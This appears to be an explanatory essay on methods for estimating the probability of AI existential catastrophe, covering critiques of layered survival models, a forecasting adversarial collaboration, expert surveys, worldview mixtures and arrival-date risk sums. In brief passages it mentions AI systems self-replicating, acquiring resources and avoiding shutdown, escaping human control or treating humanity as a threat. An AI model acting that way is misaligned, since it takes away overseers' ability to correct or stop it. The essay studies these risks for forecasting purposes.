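A ban on powerful AI could also count as a crude form of oversight, and it too is unavailable by this point. Splitting the 50% into three equal parts and keeping only one raises P(doom) to 10.4%.

The 50% in the original calculation applies only if alignment has failed, so it shouldn't include methods that need aligned AI. Grossi could answer that an indifferent person has no basis for that 50% and should start from the chance of oversight in general, but this starting point doesn't lead to a single answer either.

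In 100 hypothetical worlds where both plateaus have failed, alignment succeeds in 50. On Grossi's equal division, oversight that does not rely on aligned AI works in 25 of the 100. If these 25 are spread evenly across aligned and misaligned worlds, half of them are misaligned, so oversight prevents catastrophe in a quarter of the 50 misaligned worlds and P(doom) is 9.4%. But Cappelen and colleagues define oversight as occurring only when alignment has failed. All 25 are then misaligned worlds, so oversight prevents catastrophe in half of the 50 and P(doom) is 6.25% again.

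Grossi also assumes that aligned AI would always provide oversight. AI-based oversight would then work in all 50 aligned worlds, but under the equal division it works in only 25, so the two assumptions contradict each other.

The result also depends on how finely someone divides oversight into methods. If they list one method that needs aligned AI and three that don't, the same reasoning gives 7.8%. Grossi acknowledges that the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities when there is no reason to favour any possibility, is controversial. The argument is still a useful warning to anyone who estimates the chance of oversight while imagining that aligned AI will do the monitoring.

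### Unknown odds

Grossi also follows the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes in separating risk, where the odds are known, from uncertainty, where they are unknown or undefined. The formula covers only risk, and Grossi thinks it leaves out two kinds of uncertainty.

There may be ways to survive that nobody has thought of. Adding a layer for "other survival stories" with a 50% chance of success halves P(doom) from 6.25% to 3.1%. If that layer contains four separate stories, each with a 50% chance, P(doom) falls to 0.39%. Grossi concludes that we probably can't give a number or even a range for P(doom) without making some assumption about the unknown stories.

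This goes too far, because an additional way to survive can only lower the probability that every way fails. If the conditional probabilities for the four known layers are right, their product is an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe. Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, makes this point and gives an example of a way to survive that the four layers leave out, in which many misaligned AI systems of similar power stop one another from taking over. Dung suggests pairing the upper bound with a lower bound from arguments that describe particular routes to catastrophe, such as Carlsmith's. If the lower bound exceeds the upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

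Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method gives an upper bound and are willing to add Dung's example as a fifth story, but they doubt that they have missed much. They compare the problem to predicting whether a friend will come to a party, where a short list of obvious reasons for staying away covers most cases. The comparison is weak because people know from experience why friends miss parties, but have no experience of a civilisation surviving extremely powerful AI. The bound also holds only if the probabilities are conditional. In the example with hard and easy worlds, entering 50% for every layer gives a supposed upper bound of 6.25%, when the actual risk is 32.8%.

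The other kind of uncertainty is about the consequences of an action. Grossi describes a warning shot that leads to an attempted ban, after which AI research loses its funding. Powerful AI emerges anyway, mostly by improving itself, and people are less able to control it because their methods are out of date. The AI might also conclude from the attempted ban that humanity is a threat to it. So a failed attempt at a cultural plateau could make both oversight and alignment less likely.

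Grossi says the model doesn't really represent this situation. The formula can allow for it, because the probabilities that assume no ban should average over worlds where an attempt at a ban failed and worlds where nobody tried. But anyone deciding whether to attempt a ban needs separate figures for the two cases. Suppose that without an attempt, alignment and oversight each fail 50% of the time, for a 25% risk. An attempt has a 30% chance of success, but if it fails, the chance that oversight fails rises to 70%. The risk with an attempt is then 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 24.5%, almost the same as without one.

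### Avoiding several bad outcomes

Overlap between different kinds of catastrophe lowers the total risk, as it does for alternative routes to a single catastrophe.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a failure-mode analysis from October 2026, Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three permanent outcomes: human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and loss of meaningful human influence over the future. The third could include the world of AI political control that *AI Survival Stories* counts as survival. They explain that multiplying the chances of avoiding each outcome doesn't generally give the chance of avoiding all three, because the outcomes can overlap and share causes.

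They give no numerical estimates, but an invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose the chance of extinction is 5%, and the chances of permanent collapse and permanent loss of influence are 10% each. Extinction also causes the other two, so each 10% includes the 5%. If the outcomes don't otherwise overlap, the chance of at least one is 5% + 5% + 5% = 15%, which leaves an 85% chance of avoiding them all. Multiplying 95%, 90% and 90% gives only 77%, because it counts extinction more than once.

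The analysis also separates the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe from the chance of avoiding every permanent outcome if one occurs:

P(permanent outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − P(avoiding all permanent outcomes | catastrophe)) + P(permanent outcome without such a catastrophe)

The last term covers cases such as a gradual loss of human influence. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that prevention and recovery may depend on the same institutions, communications and infrastructure. The failures that allow a catastrophe could then also make recovery less likely, so a forecaster shouldn't use recovery rates from ordinary disasters.

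A safeguard can also make recovery look less likely while reducing the total risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance of catastrophe and humanity would recover in half of the cases, which leaves a 5% risk of permanent catastrophe. A new safeguard prevents four-fifths of the recoverable catastrophes and one-fifth of the others. The chance of catastrophe falls to 5% and the risk of permanent catastrophe falls to 4%, but the chance of recovery after a catastrophe drops from 50% to 20%.

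## Skeptical and concerned forecasters: separate worldviews or correlated beliefs?

In the example with hard and easy worlds, the common cause was how dangerous AI really is. A forecaster's answers can also be correlated because they all come from one general view of AI. If most people hold one of two such views, asking which view is right may be more useful than estimating each part of the risk separately.

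### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran it in April and May 2023 with 11 "skeptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. The skeptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had each put the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 below 1% in an FRI tournament the year before. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI, and FRI expected each of them to put the risk above 10%. Open Philanthropy paid for the project, and its staff suggested some of the concerned participants.

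An existential catastrophe here means extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Participants made forecasts, debated online and had a call with someone from the other group every two weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The skeptics' median estimate of the risk by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate caused little of this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously. Both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to be the main reason they still disagreed.

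### Agreement about powerful AI, disagreement about what follows

The groups hardly differed on the usual kind of timeline question. Asked whether AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, the median skeptic gave a 90% chance and the median concerned participant 88%. But when FRI asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450, with three skeptics answering "never".

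The skeptics expected many important tasks to keep needing people, as happened with self-driving cars, and expected robots to improve more slowly than software. They also gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely deployed, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

Multiplying the chance of arrival by the risk given arrival would hide this disagreement. The arrival figures are nearly equal, so the whole gap between 0.12% and 20% would appear in the second factor and look like a dispute about safety, even though part of it is about takeoff speed.

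The groups were closer on a wider set of bad outcomes, which included extinction, the loss of half the population, and very low human well-being because of AI.

| Period | Concerned median | Skeptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

(The skeptics' medians for the three periods add up to about 40%, not 30%, because medians of separate answers don't have to add up.) Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that disagreement shrinks over longer horizons and for a broader range of harms. Most of the reduction comes from the broader range of harms. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned median is about 170 times the skeptic median. For the broader range of harms, the concerned median is less than five times as high before 2100 and 1.3 times as high over 1,000 years.

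### What the best crux could settle

A crux is a question whose answer would noticeably change someone's estimate. FRI and the participants proposed about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which would have answers by 2030. Participants then spent ten minutes forecasting each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four others.

The crux that would bring the groups closest together was whether an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, such as METR, will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median skeptic 1%.

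Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the effect of learning the answer for all 121 pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant. In the pair with the median result, the skeptic puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and would barely change that estimate after either answer. The concerned participant puts it at 22.9%, and would go up to 30.5% after a yes and down to 19.4% after a no. A yes would widen the gap between them to about 30 percentage points, and a no would narrow it to 19. The skeptic gives a yes a 15% chance and the concerned participant gives it 31.5%, which the study pools to 22%. On the study's logarithmic measure, the answer is expected to close 5.35% of their disagreement. If the gap is measured in percentage points instead, the answer is expected to close about 4.6% of it.

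One question probably couldn't close much more of the gap, because people with coherent beliefs can't expect evidence to move them in a particular direction. The concerned participant's expected estimate after the answer is 31.5% × 30.5% + 68.5% × 19.4%, which is 22.9% again, so that person expects the question to close none of the gap. The 4.6% appears only because the pooled probability of a yes is lower than theirs. A single question can settle most of a dispute only if the two sides disagree about how likely each answer is but agree on what each answer would imply.

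The effects of several cruxes can't be added up either, because FRI didn't ask how participants would respond to combinations of answers. Ten cruxes that each close 5% of the gap might together close half of it, or they might all close the same 5%.

### How coherent were the forecasts?

For each crux, participants gave the probability of catastrophe, the probability of a yes, and the probability of catastrophe after a yes. Together these imply the probability of catastrophe after a no:

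P(catastrophe | no) = (P(catastrophe) − P(yes) × P(catastrophe | yes)) / (1 − P(yes))

If the result is negative, the three answers contradict each other. FRI asked people to revise such answers and dropped the six sets that were still contradictory. It also dropped seven sets that implied a probability of exactly 0% or 100%, which it took to be mistakes. In total, it dropped 13 of 647 sets, or 2%.

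This is a good result, but the test is weak. Someone who puts the overall risk at 25% and the chance of a yes at 20% will pass whatever risk they give after a yes, because even an answer of 100% would account for only 20 of the 25 percentage points. The test is much stricter for skeptics. Someone who puts the overall risk at 0.1% and the chance of a yes at 10% will fail if they put the risk after a yes above 1%.

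Coherent answers can also be unstable. The concerned group's median chance of a yes on the METR question was 40% in the ten-minute version, which eight of them answered, and 25% in the one-hour version, which all 11 answered. Rosenberg and colleagues note that concerned participants often said particular policies would hardly change their estimates, yet some made large changes during the project because of new attention from policymakers.

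### Four disagreements

Most of the written arguments concerned four questions.

| Question | Skeptics | Concerned participants |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI become capable enough by 2100? | It needs new breakthroughs and better robots, and adoption is slow | Current methods may be enough, and AI will speed up AI research |
| Will AI have goals that lead it to kill everyone? | Few possible goals do, and AI trained on human data should learn human values | Many goals give AI a reason to take resources from people, and extinction could be a side effect |
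| Will killing everyone remain hard? | People are adaptable and live in many remote places | A much smarter AI could find methods that nobody has thought of |
| Will society respond well enough? | People will react to growing harm and put safeguards in place | Regulation usually follows accidents, and competition discourages caution |

The first question is about timelines and takeoff speed, the second is about alignment difficulty and the fourth is about societal response. Each group tends to take the same side on all four. This is weaker evidence for two worldviews than it seems, because FRI recruited people by their overall estimates, and this alone can make their answers to the four questions correlate.

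Suppose that catastrophe requires two steps and that everyone gives each step a probability of either 90% or 5%. If all four combinations of answers are equally common, the two beliefs are uncorrelated. The overall estimates are 81% for people who give both steps 90%, 0.25% for people who give both 5%, and 4.5% for everyone else. A study that recruits only people below 1% or above 10% will leave out everyone with mixed answers, so the two beliefs will correlate perfectly in its sample. The collaboration is therefore a good way to learn why people at the extremes disagree, but it doesn't reliably measure how strongly these beliefs correlate among forecasters in general.

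### Evidence for deeper differences

Rosenberg and colleagues also argue that the groups' worldviews differ beyond AI. Skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that extinction would require a long chain of unlikely failures. Concerned participants tended to think that a long chain of successes would be needed to survive. One participant called these approaches "default-success" and "default-failure". They resemble the two ways of dividing up the argument that Carlsmith and Soares disagreed about. A person's starting assumption could affect every later estimate.

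A call between Blake, a skeptic, and Wesley, a concerned participant (both aliases), shows how this can happen. Blake doubted that current safeguards were sufficient and didn't know whether people would invent better ones in time, but still put the risk at about one in a thousand. Wesley couldn't see how these views fitted together. The moderator suggested that Blake was assigning a lot of probability to outcomes nobody had thought of. Wesley then asked why humans should end up fine in 99% of those. They disagreed largely about what to expect when no specific prediction can be trusted, which a list of steps to catastrophe doesn't capture.

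The groups also trusted different people. For the skeptics, the most informative crux was whether superforecasters would become more worried about AI. For the concerned group, the most informative crux with an answer by 2030 was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. This wouldn't change the median skeptic's estimate at all. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants treated a change of mind as a sign of persuasive new evidence only if they already respected the person's reasoning.

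None of this measures how the participants think about subjects other than AI. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary of the project objected that the concerned group's greater trust in multi-step arguments is a general difference in worldview only if the group reasons the same way about other questions. Another suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, whatever kind of argument they prefer. Both objections are reasonable, and a similar project on an unrelated topic could test them.

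### Field's two clusters

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, identifies two camps from respondents' ratings of nine statements on a five-point scale. Respondents who thought future AI would be a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that people could always turn it off and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. Field calls this the "AI as controllable tool" view. Those with the "AI as uncontrollable agent" view expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

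Unlike FRI, Field didn't select people for extreme estimates. But only about 10% of the 1,090 people who received the survey by email responded, and people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond. Only 87 respondents reached the final third of the survey. The two clusters come from a diagram of the most strongly correlated statements, which links those with a correlation of at least 0.25. Field doesn't describe a formal cluster analysis, which could have tested whether two groups fit the answers better than one continuous range of opinion.

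Safety researchers, who made up about 9% of the sample, may also account for a good part of the pattern. Most came through the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. On average, they rated "catastrophic risks are overstated" at 1.6 out of 5 and "we can always turn off AIs" at 1.3, compared with 3.3 and 2.9 for academics. This difference alone would produce a correlation of about 0.15 between ratings of the two statements, even if the ratings were unrelated within each profession.

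Many respondents also held views from both clusters. Of those surveyed, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both statements. The statements are compatible because a risk can be overstated and still deserve concern.

### The worldview mixture

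In a worldview mixture, each general view has a weight (w₁, w₂ and so on), and the weights add up to 100%:

P(catastrophe) = w₁ × P(catastrophe | view 1) + w₂ × P(catastrophe | view 2) + …

Suppose that catastrophe requires three conditions, such as an early arrival, hard alignment and a poor response from society. An optimistic worldview gives each condition a 20% chance and a pessimistic one gives each an 80% chance. The conditions are independent within each worldview, and both worldviews have a weight of 50%. The total is:

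0.5 × 0.2³ + 0.5 × 0.8³ = 26%

Each condition has an overall probability of 50%, so someone who treated them as independent would get 0.5³, or 12.5%.

Suppose the first condition holds. This was four times as likely under the pessimistic worldview, so the weight of that worldview rises from 50% to 80%. The chance that the other two conditions also hold is then 0.8 × 0.8² + 0.2 × 0.2², or 52%, compared with 25% if the conditions were independent. In the mixture, an early arrival is bad news about alignment and society's response even if it has no effect on either, because it is evidence that the pessimists are right.

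### A different model with the same total

A forecaster could get the same 26% without assuming separate worldviews by using a Gaussian copula, a standard way to correlate conditions while keeping each one's probability fixed. The copula gives each condition a hidden score drawn from a bell curve, and the condition holds if its score is above a threshold. If the scores are correlated, the conditions tend to hold or fail together.

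For three conditions at 50% each, where any two scores have a correlation of r, the formulas are:

P(a given pair holds) = 1/4 + arcsin(r) / 2π

P(all three hold) = 1/8 + 3 × arcsin(r) / 4π

In the worldview mixture, any two conditions both hold with probability 0.5 × 0.2² + 0.5 × 0.8², or 34%, so each pair has a correlation of 0.36. The copula matches this when the correlation between the hidden scores is about 0.54. The chance that all three conditions hold is then 26%, as in the mixture.

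The match is exact because both models are symmetric, so the chance that all three conditions hold equals the chance that none does. The chance that none holds is 1 − 3 × 50% + 3 × 34% − P(all three), which equals P(all three) only if P(all three) is 26%. Learning that one condition holds raises the chance of all three to 52% in both models. So neither the original estimate nor the updated one can show whether a forecaster is choosing between two worldviews or has a continuous range of correlated beliefs.

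The two models' predictions differ as we observe more outcomes. If the first ten in a long series of similar conditions all turn out to be true, the mixture gives the next one an 80% chance, because the pessimistic worldview is now almost certainly right and the mixture never goes above 80%. The copula gives about 92%, and would keep rising towards 100% if more conditions turned out to be true.

The mixture and the copula also give different totals when the worldviews have uneven weights. If the pessimistic worldview has a weight of 20%, each condition has a probability of 32% and the mixture's total is 10.9%. A copula that matches the probability of each condition and each pair of conditions gives about 9.7%. Independence would give 3.3%, so in this example ignoring the correlation causes a much larger error than choosing the wrong model of it.

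The mixture also explains the correlation between beliefs through separate worldviews, which the copula doesn't include. This makes evidence against a whole worldview useful. In the original example, discrediting the optimistic worldview would raise the total from 26% to 51%, while discrediting the pessimistic one would lower it to 0.8%.

The METR question is an example of such evidence. Suppose an onlooker thinks the skeptics and the concerned group are equally likely to be right, and treats each group's median answers as one person's beliefs. The onlooker's initial estimate of the risk is about 12%. A yes is 25 times as likely if the concerned group is right, so it would raise the weight on that group from 50% to 96% and the risk estimate to 24%. A no would lower the estimate to about 10%. The median concerned participant would move only to 25% after a yes or 23% after a no. An undecided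 person can thus learn a lot about which side to trust from a crux that does little to bring the two sides together.

The onlooker assumes that a group that is right about 2030 is also likely to be right about 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues do not settle how far this is true. If beliefs about the two dates are only loosely connected, the onlooker should change their view less.

### People who mix the bundles

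Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that their participants formed two blocs, and write that they seem to have measured many sets of views. At the end of the project, the skeptics' estimates of the risk ranged from 0.0001% to 2%, and the lowest estimate in the concerned group was only slightly higher, at 2.4%. The skeptics' highest and lowest estimates differed by a factor of 20,000, while the two groups' medians differed by a factor of about 170.

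Participants also disagreed with members of their own group about cause and effect. They estimated the probability that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. The median was 43% in the concerned group and 2% among the skeptics, and the two groups' forecasts did not overlap. Across all participants, this forecast had a correlation of 0.72 with the estimate of catastrophe, though recruiting people with extreme views probably raised that figure. Six of the 11 concerned participants said such growth would lower their estimate of the risk, and five said it would raise it, whereas a two-worldview model would suggest that rapid growth is a sign of danger.

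The participant with the alias Vincent would go up to 60% if the growth happened and down to 14% if it didn't, because AI that can transform the economy is also powerful enough to be dangerous. Stella would go down to 1% if it happened and up to 20% if it didn't. The question counted only output under human control, so Stella took such growth to mean that people had learned to control powerful AI. People who expect rapid growth also tend to expect catastrophe, but we can't tell from this correlation across people how any one of them would react if the growth happened.

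Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, combine views that skeptical and concerned forecasters usually hold separately. They consider advanced AI a transformative technology that could benefit society broadly. But they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than the speed of technical progress will. They want many kinds of defence against AI risks, not only alignment, and consider society's resilience the most neglected.

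Kapoor and colleagues place opinions about AI on a chart with two axes, one for how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society and the other for how seriously they take the obstacles. Their own position is high on both. People who are high only on the first hold what they call technological determinism, the view that superintelligence will overcome the obstacles. They attribute this view to many heads of AI companies, who often expect excellent results from superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise observed in an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), that utopian and dystopian visions both tend to treat AI as something like a separate species. Utopians and pessimists can thus agree about timelines and takeoff speed and still expect opposite outcomes.

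Mixed views like these weaken the correlation. If each of three conditions has a probability of either 20% or 80%, there are two uniform worldviews and six mixed ones. When all the weight is divided equally between the two uniform worldviews, the probability of catastrophe is 26%. It falls to 17% when half the weight is divided equally among the six mixed ones instead, and to 12.5%, the same as under independence, when all eight have equal weight. Each condition has an overall probability of 50% in all three cases.

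In arguing against technological determinism, Kapoor and colleagues dispute the causal model rather than the value of a parameter. The two sides could agree on how fast AI will improve and still disagree about whether faster improvement would speed up AI's effects. Averaging their probabilities for each step would hide this disagreement, while a mixture of worldviews can preserve it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that determinists put the chance of rapid effects on society at 90% if AI improves quickly and 10% if it improves slowly, while people who believe in obstacles put it at 30% in both cases. Someone who gives the two views equal weight, and thinks both are equally good at predicting the speed of improvement, will put the chance of rapid effects at 60% if AI improves quickly. If AI does improve quickly but the effects are slow, the weight on the second view rises to 87.5%, because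 people who believe in obstacles gave slow effects a 70% chance and determinists gave them only 10%. The chance of rapid effects after the next period of quick improvement is then 37.5%. Someone who had averaged the two views into a single fixed probability would still say 60%.

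## Catastrophe risk by arrival date: Lifland's 2022 forecasts

Someone who starts to expect AI sooner has a reason to change their estimate of catastrophe only if they think the risk depends on when AI arrives. In *Forecasting thread* (2022), Eli Lifland, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, invited readers of two online forums to estimate, for each of five periods, the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe if AGI arrived then. Lifland knew of no earlier survey that had asked this. About 40 people answered for each period. Lifland also answered, and estimated how likely AGI was to arrive in each period.

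| AGI arrives | Lifland's probability of arrival | Lifland's risk | Median risk, all respondents | Middle half of respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | 87% | 74–95% |
| 2025 to 2030 | 8% | 60% | 74% | 53–90% |
| 2030 to 2040 | 28% | 55% | 65% | 41–75% |
| 2040 to 2060 | 25% | 50% | 46% | 25–54% |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% | 34% | 15–45% |

(The medians and ranges count only once a respondent who voted twice by mistake.)

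Respondents' estimates of the risk for an arrival between 2030 and 2040 ranged from 3% to 96%. Most gave lower risks for later arrivals, but they disagreed on how much lower. Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, gave 12% for 2025 to 2030 and 4% for after 2060, a fall of two-thirds. Lifland's estimate falls by only a quarter between the same periods. Two respondents gave clearly higher risks for later arrivals, and one of their estimates rose from 36% to 63%.

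These were forum readers already interested in AI risk, so the medians don't represent experts in general. The thread also had no definition of AGI (one reader asked for one and got no answer), so some of the spread may come from people picturing different systems.

### Summing over arrival dates

Lifland's answers include the figures needed to add up risk over arrival dates, which the 2023 survey lacked. Multiplying each period's probability of arrival by its risk and adding the results gives 0.65% + 4.8% + 15.4% + 12.5% + 17.1%, or 50.45%. Lifland had started from an overall estimate of about 50% and translated it very roughly into the five risks, so the match shows that the figures are consistent but adds no evidence for 50%.

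The five arrival probabilities used as weights in this sum add up to 100%, with no separate term for AGI never arriving. Moving 8 of the last 38 percentage points to "never", with zero risk, would lower the total by 8% × 45%, or 3.6 percentage points.

If w is the weight on a period and r is the risk for that period, a new timeline that leaves the risks the same changes the total by:

change = (new w₁ − old w₁) × r₁ + … + (new w₅ − old w₅) × r₅

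The changes in the weights add up to zero, so adding ten points to the risk in every period would raise the old and new totals equally and leave the gap between them unchanged. Only the differences in risk between periods matter, so two people who disagree about the level of risk can still agree about how much a shorter timeline should raise their estimate.

### What a shorter timeline does to the total

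Lifland's 2022 weights put the median arrival date at about 2050. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives Lifland's later medians as 2038 in January 2024, 2031 in April 2025 and 2035 in January 2026. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Lifland's median for full automation of coding, an earlier milestone, from early 2032 to mid-2030.

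Suppose the weights on the last four periods are now 30%, 45%, 15% and 10%. This puts the median at about 2034, close to Lifland's January 2026 figure. The table applies both sets of weights to three sets of risks. The steeper set of risks is invented, with 60% for each of the first two periods, then 40%, 20% and 10%.

| Risks used | Lifland's 2022 weights | Illustrative new weights |
|---|---|---|
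| Lifland's | 50.45% | 54.75% |
| Steeper | 25.4% | 40% |
| Respondents' medians | 49.4% | 61.8% |

Bringing the median forward by about 16 years adds only 4.3 points to Lifland's total. Even moving all the weight from after 2060 to 2025–2030 would add only 15 points, the difference between Lifland's risks for those two periods. With the steeper risks, the same 16-year change adds 14.6 points and makes catastrophe more than one and a half times as likely. Risks that steep are plausible, since one respondent gave 67%, 50%, 20% and 10% for the last four periods.

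The thread also became a question on the forecasting site Metaculus (2022), which lists 50%, 50%, 28%, 16% and 15% for similar periods. It isn't clear that these are the community's forecasts, so they are weak evidence that risk falls steeply the later AI arrives.

### The conditional risks need updating too

The first of the five periods is over, and almost two years of the second have passed. Removing the first period and scaling up the other weights only changes Lifland's original total from 50.45% to 50.3%. A bigger problem is that all the risk estimates date from 2022. The 60% for an arrival between 2025 and 2030 was an average over everything that might happen in the meantime, including which methods would lead to AGI and how seriously governments would take it. Forecasters now know some of this. If that knowledge lowers every risk by five points, the total with the new weights is 49.75%,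 which cancels the effect of the shorter timeline.

A change in a forecaster's timeline can alter their conditional risk estimates even without news about safety. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose timelines were much shorter than Lifland's, gave 50% for both periods after 2040 and was surprised that these answers were so high. He said that his overall estimate would have been below 50% if he had shared some other forecasters' longer timelines. But because he expected AGI soon, he took a late arrival as a sign that something strange might have happened. For example, a frightening accident in 2025 could lead to a successful ban that lasts 15 years, until North Korea builds AGI. He thought such worlds were more dangerous because AI would by then be cheaper to build and takeoff would be faster.

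In an invented version of this case, a forecaster gives a 10% chance that AGI comes late because it is hard to build, with a 30% risk of catastrophe, and a 10% chance that it comes late because a ban eventually breaks down, with a 70% risk. Their risk given a late arrival is 50%. They then see evidence that AGI is harder to build than they thought, and raise the first chance to 30%. Late arrival is now 40% likely, and the risk if it happens is:

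(30% × 30% + 10% × 70%) / 40% = 40%

The risk has fallen only because fewer of the late arrivals now involve a ban. The forecaster has learned nothing new about how dangerous either kind of world is. Keeping the old 50% and changing only the weights would overstate the risk.

New timeline forecasts may also make different assumptions from the old ones. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and a colleague say that their forecasts now assume AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. This makes the forecasts clearer, but they no longer give the weights that the sum needs. Suppose AGI has a 30% chance of arriving by 2030 at full speed, and there is a 40% chance of a slowdown long enough to push any such arrival past 2030. The weight for the period is then 18% (30% × 60%). Someone who uses 30% instead has to combine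 it with risks that also assume no slowdown, and the result is the risk of catastrophe if nobody slows down.

### McAleese's model of delay

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) asks which arrival date for artificial superintelligence (ASI) would minimise existential risk from all causes. ASI is AI much smarter than the best humans in practically every field. McAleese guesses that ASI created in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers this risk by about one percentage point, which would bring it to zero in about 50 years.

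The straight line is also a guess. Researchers may solve the easiest problems first, which would slow later progress. But the field is growing, and work done shortly before ASI is more likely to involve the right kind of AI system. McAleese expects these effects together to produce roughly steady progress, and considers the numbers good enough for comparing risks that differ by orders of magnitude.

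Other dangers accumulate while alignment research continues. McAleese uses Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risks, which build up for as long as humanity stays in a vulnerable condition, and step risks, which come with a particular transition, such as the creation of the first ASI. Asteroids, nuclear war and climate change are state risks. Using estimates from Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, McAleese puts their total at about 0.003% a year, so a year's delay removes about 300 times as much risk as it adds.

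Other new technologies are a stronger reason to hurry. Ord's figures for engineered pandemics and other man-made risks add up to about 8% over the century, and an aligned ASI might protect people from them. McAleese compares this 8% with Ord's 10% for AI and concludes that delay is less clearly worthwhile if the other risks are as large. But the best timing depends on how fast each risk changes rather than on its total over the century. Spread evenly, 8% is about 0.08 points a year, less than a tenth of the risk reduction McAleese expects from a year of alignment research. The argument for hurrying works only if the other technologies are much more dangerous than Ord thinks, if they arrive all at once, or if alignment research is much slower than McAleese expects.

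To find the break-even point, let h be the chance that something other than AI causes a catastrophe during a year of delay. If the delay lowers the AI risk from 50% to 49%, it is worthwhile when:

(1 − h) × 51% > 50%

This holds as long as h, the yearly risk of catastrophe from other causes, is below about 2%. McAleese gives an equivalent limit, an increase of about one percentage point in total risk. Half of the catastrophes from other causes would happen in worlds where AI would have caused one anyway, so a 2% yearly risk adds only about one point to the total.

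Lifland's risks fall more slowly than this. They drop by about 0.7 percentage points a year from the middle of the second period to the middle of the third, and by 0.3 a year from there to the middle of the fourth. The two slopes also measure different things, because McAleese estimates the effect of a deliberate delay, while Lifland's answers also include what a late arrival would imply about the world.

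### Is a later arrival safer?

Lifland divided the 50% chance of avoiding catastrophe into three parts, which helps to explain the shallow slope. In 10% of cases, alignment turns out not to be very hard and common-sense precautions are enough, so the arrival date makes little difference. Another 20% depends on hard technical work, probably with weaker AI systems helping to align stronger ones. A longer timeline would let the field grow, but it could leave researchers with less time to study powerful systems, and that research may be the most useful. The last 20% requires both technical work and strong cooperation to slow development. Later arrival probably means more warning shots, which would help, but by then the leading developers might not care about alignment at all. Lifland thought the overall effect of later arrival on this part was slightly positive.

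The case for delay is only as good as the research that fills the extra time. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a final stretch of development that begins when AI can fully automate software engineering. In a scenario based on the AI Futures Project's judgments, this stretch lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible loss of control. If a company put all its computing power into safety research, it would halve the danger of every later model about every 2.9 months. Suppose it does this for a year and then develops AI on the original schedule. Where m is the number of months needed to halve the danger, the risk is roughly:

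1 − exp(−1.386 / 2^(12/m))

An accumulated danger of 1.386 corresponds to a 75% risk. With m at 2.9 months, the risk falls to about 8%. If safety research is half as productive, the risk falls to 28%, and if the research achieves nothing, the risk stays at 75%. The formula leaves out the danger from models already in use during the pause. Under Gan's own policy, the company also puts spare computing power into safety research after the pause, and the risk falls to 8% even if the research is somewhat less productive. The scenario shows how steep the slope could be, but nobody has measured how productive safety research is.

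Delay can also make the situation worse. McAleese worries about a hardware overhang, in which computer chips become so cheap and powerful that many organisations can afford to build ASI. They might race each other, and small teams might have no money for safety. A war or worsening relations between great powers could also make cooperation harder. But genetic engineering might eventually produce people better at solving alignment, although they would probably speed up AI as well.

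The effect of politics is hard to predict. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) expects that if transformative AI arrives in 2035 or later, the world will differ a lot from today's in its geopolitics, technology and public attitudes to AI, possibly with widespread unemployment. Ord reads Kokotajlo's forecast as a 28% chance of arrival during the current American presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later still. Forecasters who think the risk depends heavily on who governs may find presidential terms more useful than Lifland's decades.

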